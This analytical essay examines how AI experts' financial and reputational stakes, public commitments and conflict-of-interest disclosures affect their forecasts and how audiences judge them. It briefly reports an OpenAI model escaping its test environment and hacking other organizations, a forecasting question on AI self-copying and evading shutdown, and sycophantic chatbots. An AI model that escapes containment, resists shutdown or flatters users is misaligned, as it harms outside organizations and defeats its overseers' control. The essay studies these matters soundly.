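In August 2026 Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but staff expected more progress. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while employed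 Americans expected 28 percent. Sacher and colleagues then used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth these answers implied for 2030. The median was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public.

Anthropic published these results a month before its shares began trading, so it had a reason to like them. Its employees would also gain if investors came to share their expectations. But an employee's belief that AI will do three-quarters of her job is not obviously wishful thinking.

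Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the groups seem to reason similarly from different experiences. Among staff, 59 percent said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

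Comparing Anthropic's staff with the public also mixes the effect of working for an AI company with the effect of knowing about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes wide gaps between AI experts in general and the public on jobs, the economy and healthcare. University researchers would be a better comparison group for Anthropic's staff.

A difference in views between company staff and university researchers would not show that the job had changed anyone's mind, because people tend to join companies whose outlook they share. Nolan describes Anthropic as built around the fear that AI could end humanity. It has attracted true believers and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, as well as people hoping to profit from the share sale.

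Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers expect very powerful AI within ten years. If 30 percent of them and 10 percent of the others take jobs at AI companies, the companies will hire 200 researchers, of whom 150, or 75 percent, expect powerful AI soon. Among the 800 who stay in universities, only 350, or 44 percent, expect it. A survey would find a 31-point gap between the two groups even though nobody had changed their mind.

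Companies that warn of catastrophe may also attract worried people, while companies whose leaders mock the warnings may attract skeptics. If a survey puts both staffs in a single "industry" category, their views can cancel out, which is another possible reason Grace found the same median in industry and academia.

Anthropic could survey new employees in their first week and again a year later to find out how much of the gap comes from selection. If 91 percent of new arrivals already expected a Nobel-level discovery, selection or earlier experience would explain the gap. If the percentage rose during the year, the cause could be daily work with AI or the employees' stock. A researcher could tell these two apart by asking the same questions of people at other companies who use the same tools as heavily but own no stock in an AI company.

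### Public commitment and fame

An expert's past statements may constrain her beliefs more than her employer does. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their judgments gave in to the group much less often than students who had only decided privately.

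In that experiment the committed students were right to hold firm, because the group was wrong. Commitment is harmful when the pressure to change comes from evidence. Someone who has publicly ridiculed or spread fears of AI may then hold on to a mistake.

Psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how well prominent experts forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 forecasts over some two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change, and the experts gave a probability for each. On average they did no better than someone who always gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

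Experts whom the media frequently consulted tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to their style of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many small ones and doubt themselves more. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs tell the simple, confident stories that make good television. An editor who picks guests for their confidence will therefore tend to pick worse forecasters without meaning to.

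If the same is true of AI, the most prominent optimists, skeptics and people who predict catastrophe should all be less reliable than little-known experts. Nobody appears to have checked. Grace and colleagues could, because they asked respondents when AI would manage each of 39 tasks, and some of the answers are now testable. They could score each respondent's accuracy and compare it with how often the news mentions that person. Outsiders could not, because respondents were promised anonymity.

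### Eight weeks of argument

Tetlock also took part in a project to see whether long debate would bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an eight-week debate about AI among 22 people in 2023. Half were AI specialists worried about catastrophe, and half were skeptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

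The superforecasters and AI specialists had spent weeks on each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain the remaining gap. Public commitment is also a poor explanation, because the main results are group medians and nobody had to retract anything under their own name. Professional stakes may have influenced both groups somewhat, since superforecasters too have a reputation to protect, in their case for not getting carried away.

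The project found a deeper source of disagreement in the participants' assumptions about the long run. The two groups expected broadly similar things by 2030. They looked for questions that would be settled by then and might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity at 30 percent, and the worried participants put it at 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

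### Forecasts that changed in 2026

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged it a basically reasonable account of the first four years, although the blog's author helped to write the sequel, AI 2027, and is not a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo between the two forecasts and limited what he could say publicly about the future, so the sequel appeared only after he had left. This doesn't show whether working there changed his beliefs.

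The sequel, the scenario *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and made Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project famous. Despite the date in its title, by the end of 2025 his median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, was late 2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his forecast to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The next update shortened the project's forecasts slightly again. By November, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

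The move to 2029 is better evidence of open-mindedness than the move back, because it made the scenario's title look wrong. The November forecast also assumes that companies do not slow down, so if they do and such AI does not arrive in 2027, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Admitting a mistake does less damage to forecasters' reputations when others are admitting the same one, and both groups' changes were in the news that November. Someone who had shortened a forecast a year earlier, against the trend, would have put their reputation at greater risk.

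Others have changed part of their view. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI was a "normal technology" that would change society over decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. Their 2025 argument already relied on slow adoption, which is a reply to critics who might say that they have just given up the points they were losing. New mathematical proofs don't count for much against that argument, but rapid change in ordinary companies would.

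### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their research on neural networks. They had similar expertise and a similar stake in their field's reputation, but they now disagree about AI's dangers as much as any experts do. Field cites Hinton and Bengio as saying that AI could endanger civilization, and LeCun as estimating the risk of catastrophe at below 1 percent.

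Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023, when he left Google, he said he no longer believed this, partly because many copies of a digital model can immediately share what each has learned, which human brains cannot do. He later put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had also thought human-level AI was far off. In 2023, the year he signed the pause letter, he said it might be only years or a few decades away. He has written about how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their work could be harmful.

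LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous" that same year. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that people can design later systems to be controllable. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to pursue a different approach.

Their employers do not explain well how the views of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio developed. Hinton changed his mind while he still worked for Google, and LeCun kept his position after leaving Meta. Each man now has a stake in his present view. LeCun's company stands to gain if he is right about language models, and Bengio runs a nonprofit for safer AI that has taken money from donors who worry about the technology. But all three stated their positions before they had those stakes.

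Hinton and LeCun have both made predictions that failed. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. That year he told The New York Times that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

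### Reputation or evidence

An expert who doesn't change her mind may have seen nothing that should change it. To check, Tetlock asked experts in advance how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various events would be if that view were right and if a rival view were right. Once the outcomes were known, he could calculate from these answers how much each expert's confidence should have changed.

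Suppose that in 2023 a skeptic was 80 percent sure that language models could not do original mathematics. She thought the chance that one would prove a famous conjecture by the end of 2026 was 5 percent if she was right and 50 percent if she was wrong. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bayes' rule would cut her confidence to about 29 percent. If she still says 70 percent, she has lowered her confidence by only about a fifth as much as the rule requires.

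The same check can show that someone was right to barely change her view. Suppose an expert was 60 percent sure in 2023 that advanced AI was extremely dangerous. She gave a 30 percent chance of a major disaster by the end of 2026 if she was right and 2 percent if she was wrong. If no disaster happens, her confidence should fall only to about 52 percent, so critics would be mistaken to call her stubborn for staying near her old figure.

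Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed usually changed their views less than their own earlier answers implied they should, and that hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, changed theirs least. They often said that the event had almost happened or that they had been wrong only about the timing. Such a defense is sometimes true, and Hinton's may be, but it is more convincing if the expert also says when the prediction would count as wrong.

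If an expert fell short on this test, something besides the evidence would be holding them back, but it could be habit or overconfidence as easily as reputation. A researcher could isolate reputation by repeating Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with AI forecasters. All would answer Tetlock's questions, with a random half publishing their answers under their own names and the rest answering confidentially. If the named forecasters had changed their answers much less than the others a year later, the difference would come from having taken a public position.

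No one can run that experiment on Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, whose positions have been public for years. The strongest evidence about them would be private messages in which one of them told colleagues he had changed his mind while he kept repeating the old view in public.

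## Experiments on how audiences weigh an interested source

Listeners can rarely read an expert's private messages, so they have to judge her public claims by what they know of her interests. Suppose a listener thinks an AI risk is equally likely to be small or large, so that in 100 such cases 50 would be small and 50 large. A company executive calls the risk small in 90 percent of the cases where it is small and 60 percent of the cases where it is large. He gives 45 true reassurances and 30 false ones, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief that the risk is small from 50 to 60 percent. An independent expert also calls the risk small in 90 percent of the cases where it is small, but in only 20 percent of the cases where it is large. She gives 45 true reassurances and 10 false ones, so hearing one from her should raise the listener's belief to about 82 percent.

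The listener learns more when the executive declines to reassure her. He would decline in 5 of the 50 cases where the risk is small and in 20 of the 50 where it is large, so her estimate of the chance that the risk is small should fall to 20 percent.

Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and warning about it costs an executive money. He warns 40 percent of the time when the danger is real and 2 percent of the time when it isn't, so a listener who hears a warning should be 95 percent sure of the danger. If warnings also help to sell the product, as the marketing theory holds, he might still warn 40 percent of the time when the danger is real but 20 percent of the time when it isn't. The listener should then be only 67 percent sure. Much of the quarrel over Anthropic's warnings is about how often the company would warn if there were no danger.

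Real listeners have to guess these rates, and experimenters have tested how well they do it.

### Disclosure and the coin jars

For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Some students, the advisers, examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. In only some sessions, estimators saw a note in large type disclosing that their adviser earned more when the guess was too high.

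Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
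| Typical size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about their incentive. Estimators who knew were more suspicious, and moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't. But the advice was $4 higher, so they made larger errors and earned less money.

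The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects listeners to discount what he says may exaggerate to make up for it, and he may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. The second reason could apply to a paid creator who has to name her sponsor, and perhaps to a scientist who has declared a grant.

In the coin experiment, students generally underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly distrusted it could end up further away. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses from detailed descriptions. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed the incentive and $255,394 when they had to write it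 out by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to bring them closer to the true price, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

Listeners may correct too little because they can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the answers still followed the suggestions. Someone who hears an executive put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, or an activist put it at 90 percent, may have the same trouble ignoring the number even if she distrusts the speaker.

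Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the speaker is lying. Most people who talk about AI risk probably believe what they say, so a listener who looks for lies will miss most of the bias. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. This may not apply to AI risk, because a client can learn what a jar was worth, but nobody will soon learn whether a 10 percent estimate of extinction was too high.

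### Doctors, economists and sponsored research

Doctors in one experiment heavily discounted research funded by drug companies. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, sent American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about its funding. The doctors recognized the more rigorous trials, but they had less confidence in a trial when a drug company had paid for it. They had the most confidence when the funding came from the government's National Institutes of Health. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down industry trials by a similar amount regardless of how rigorous they were.

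Doctors should have discounted the rigorous trials less if rigor leaves a sponsor less room to influence the result, and there is some evidence that it does. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023. In observational studies, where researchers only watch what happens to patients, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry money than without it. The difference was much smaller in randomized trials, so doctors who apply the same discount to both will trust industry-funded observational studies too much or industry-funded randomized trials too little. A sponsor can still choose which trials to run and publish, though, and *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) defended the doctors' caution.

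The same article notes that the doctors knew the study was about funding disclosures, which may have made them more skeptical than they would be at work. Two later experiments found less skepticism. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious drug as equally credible whether or not they read that industry had paid for it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements greatly affected their confidence.

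Barrios and colleagues also studied economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read a research finding, said how much they believed it, then read about a conflict of interest and said how that changed their trust. Trust fell by 28 percent on average. The amount of money made little difference, with a consulting fee of $10,000 reducing trust by 37 percent and one of $1 million by 44 percent. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12 percent when the company had given up that right. An AI company that lets outsiders study its models could therefore gain credibility by giving up the right to review what they write.

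People also seem to judge those who resemble them less harshly. Economists who study industries lost 36 percent of their trust in a paper on a trading strategy when its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while financial economists lost only 15 percent. When the author had testified as an expert in an antitrust case, the economists who study industries were more forgiving. AI researchers may likewise be slow to see bias in colleagues whose salaries or grants come from the same places as their own.

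Readers worried least about conflicts of interest in which an author's reputation was tied to particular findings. Barrios and colleagues estimated that this kind of conflict makes a paper 13 percent less valuable to readers, compared with 39 percent for conflicts in general. If Tetlock is right that experts cling to failed predictions, that discount may be too small. A disclosure rule that covers only money would not help readers correct it, because most would never learn that an author had spent ten years defending the same conclusion.

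These percentages depend partly on how the researchers coded the answers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent fall and "seriously" less as a 50 percent fall. They had also told people that the survey was about conflicts of interest. A reader who says she trusts a paper less may still remember its conclusion and act on it, and the coin-jar results suggest that she would.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that users who were told a chatbot was biased toward flattering them trusted it less and thought it less objective, but were about as likely as other users to be swayed by its advice. Warnings did somewhat better against political arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings, including some about the persuader's motives, modestly reduced how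 far chatbots changed people's attitudes.

### Speakers who argue against their interest

People find someone more believable when he seems to be speaking against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive to students when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. Cain cites research by Mercer (2005) finding that managers who announce bad news about future earnings seem more credible afterward, at least in the short term. By the same reasoning, Daniel Kokotajlo's readiness to give up his OpenAI shares should have made him more believable. An executive who warns about his own product would also gain credibility, but he deserves it only if the warning harms his interests.

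### Who delivers a message about AI

Polls suggest that it probably matters who is speaking in debates about AI. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, Americans' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers and international bodies, but one American in five trusted nobody.

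Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the speaker changes the effect of a message. They gave 2,142 Americans a short text with good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points from a scientist and 30.4 from a journalist. The messenger detectably affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be chance.

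This is good evidence that what people read about AI can matter much more than whose name is on it. It is weaker evidence about interested speakers, because neither messenger stood to gain from being believed. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have thought they were hearing from scientists either way.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) addresses the question more directly. In July and August 2026, Engagious played scripts in favor of AI safety rules to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script left out the three men and described how an OpenAI model had escaped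 its test environment and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face. Participants found it much more persuasive. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This may be because listeners can judge an event that has already happened without estimating an executive's honesty. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and used different people in each round, so it can't be sure what made the difference. The script was meant to win support for regulation, so its writers had a reason to look for a version that worked.

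Nobody appears to have published a randomized experiment in which the same warning about AI comes from a company head, an academic or an official. Field gave experts readings by different authors, but each reading also made a different argument, so he could not have separated the effect of the author from that of the text. A better experiment would use one warning and one reassurance, each attributed at random to one of the three speakers. To detect a 5-point difference on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher would need about 400 people in each of the six groups, or 2,400 in all. If the company head's warning persuaded more people than the academic's while his reassurance persuaded fewer, the audience would be treating his warning as a statement against his interest. If both persuaded fewer, the audience would be treating his warning as marketing,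 as it does his reassurance.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Kayser-Bril and other critics say that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines and opening paragraphs about one of three subjects: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The texts were real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that their style would not vary between groups.

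The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity for present harm rose slightly in both experiments rather than falling, though the rise in the third could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

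One result in the second experiment was in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after the same correction. The third experiment, which had more people, did not reproduce this result.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a reader who starts to fear extinction stops caring about discrimination. It is less informative about editors and lawmakers, who have limited space and time. Critics of how money and attention are divided, such as Müller and Spielkamp, could be right even if every reader is as worried about present harms as before.

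### The Harvard survey

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 more and took questions. Before and after the event, they asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, who completed both surveys.

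The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so the median can jump 20 points when a few people move up one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

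People who attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because the argument did not impress them. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group, and Soares has a large reputational stake in the result, though he and Kestin discuss most of these problems.

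Kestin and Soares think the pattern may mean that experts were better able to weigh the objections. It may also mean that newcomers had not heard the arguments before and would have been persuaded as easily by a skilled skeptic. Inviting a skilled skeptic to speak to a randomly chosen half of the audience would show which explanation is right.

### How long the effects last

The headline experiments and the Harvard survey measured opinions soon after people heard the message. Such effects can fade quickly. In a 2011 study of television advertising in a Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and three other political scientists found large effects on voters' preferences that mostly disappeared within about a week. Hoes and Gilardi did not invite participants back, so nobody knows how much of their 0.28-point effect lasted. If it halved every week, it would be less than 0.02 points after a month.

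Short experiments could also understate the effect of real coverage, because people hear about AI hundreds of times. But what they hear is often contradictory. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which tested single messages about chatbots, acknowledges that it is unclear which message would prevail when two conflict. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want stronger AI governance, concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilization, and that people's concern rose more when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

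A one-day experiment is a fair test of whether an argument can change people's views at all, but it is a poor predictor of what they will think a year later. Researchers could improve on it cheaply by asking the same people again after a month.

### What disclosure would change

Disclosure would probably make people trust interested speakers less, but it would have less effect on which arguments they believe. In the experiments, people often kept using advice they had reason to distrust, and the content of a message about AI mattered far more than its source. Many of the largest stakes are already public, so a regular reader of technology news would learn nothing new from a note about Brockman's shares. Disclosure would matter most where people don't suspect a stake, as with influencers who don't name their sponsor.

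A US study described by ANU Reporter (2024) found that information about scientists' financial motives reduced trust in science. The psychologist Kimin Eom, who discussed the findings, fears that technology companies' funding of AI research could do the same. Only 2 percent of the economists whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed thought their profession disclosed its conflicts of interest properly, so honest researchers already lose trust because others fail to disclose theirs.

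Disclosure also cannot restore an argument that nobody heard. In the example at the start, each side began with a hundred equally sound arguments, and modest advantages at three stages let 51 through from the better-funded side and 22 from the other. If all 51 carried a note about their funding, and listeners gave them 39 percent less weight, the average discount that Barrios and colleagues estimated, they would count for about 31, still well ahead of 22.
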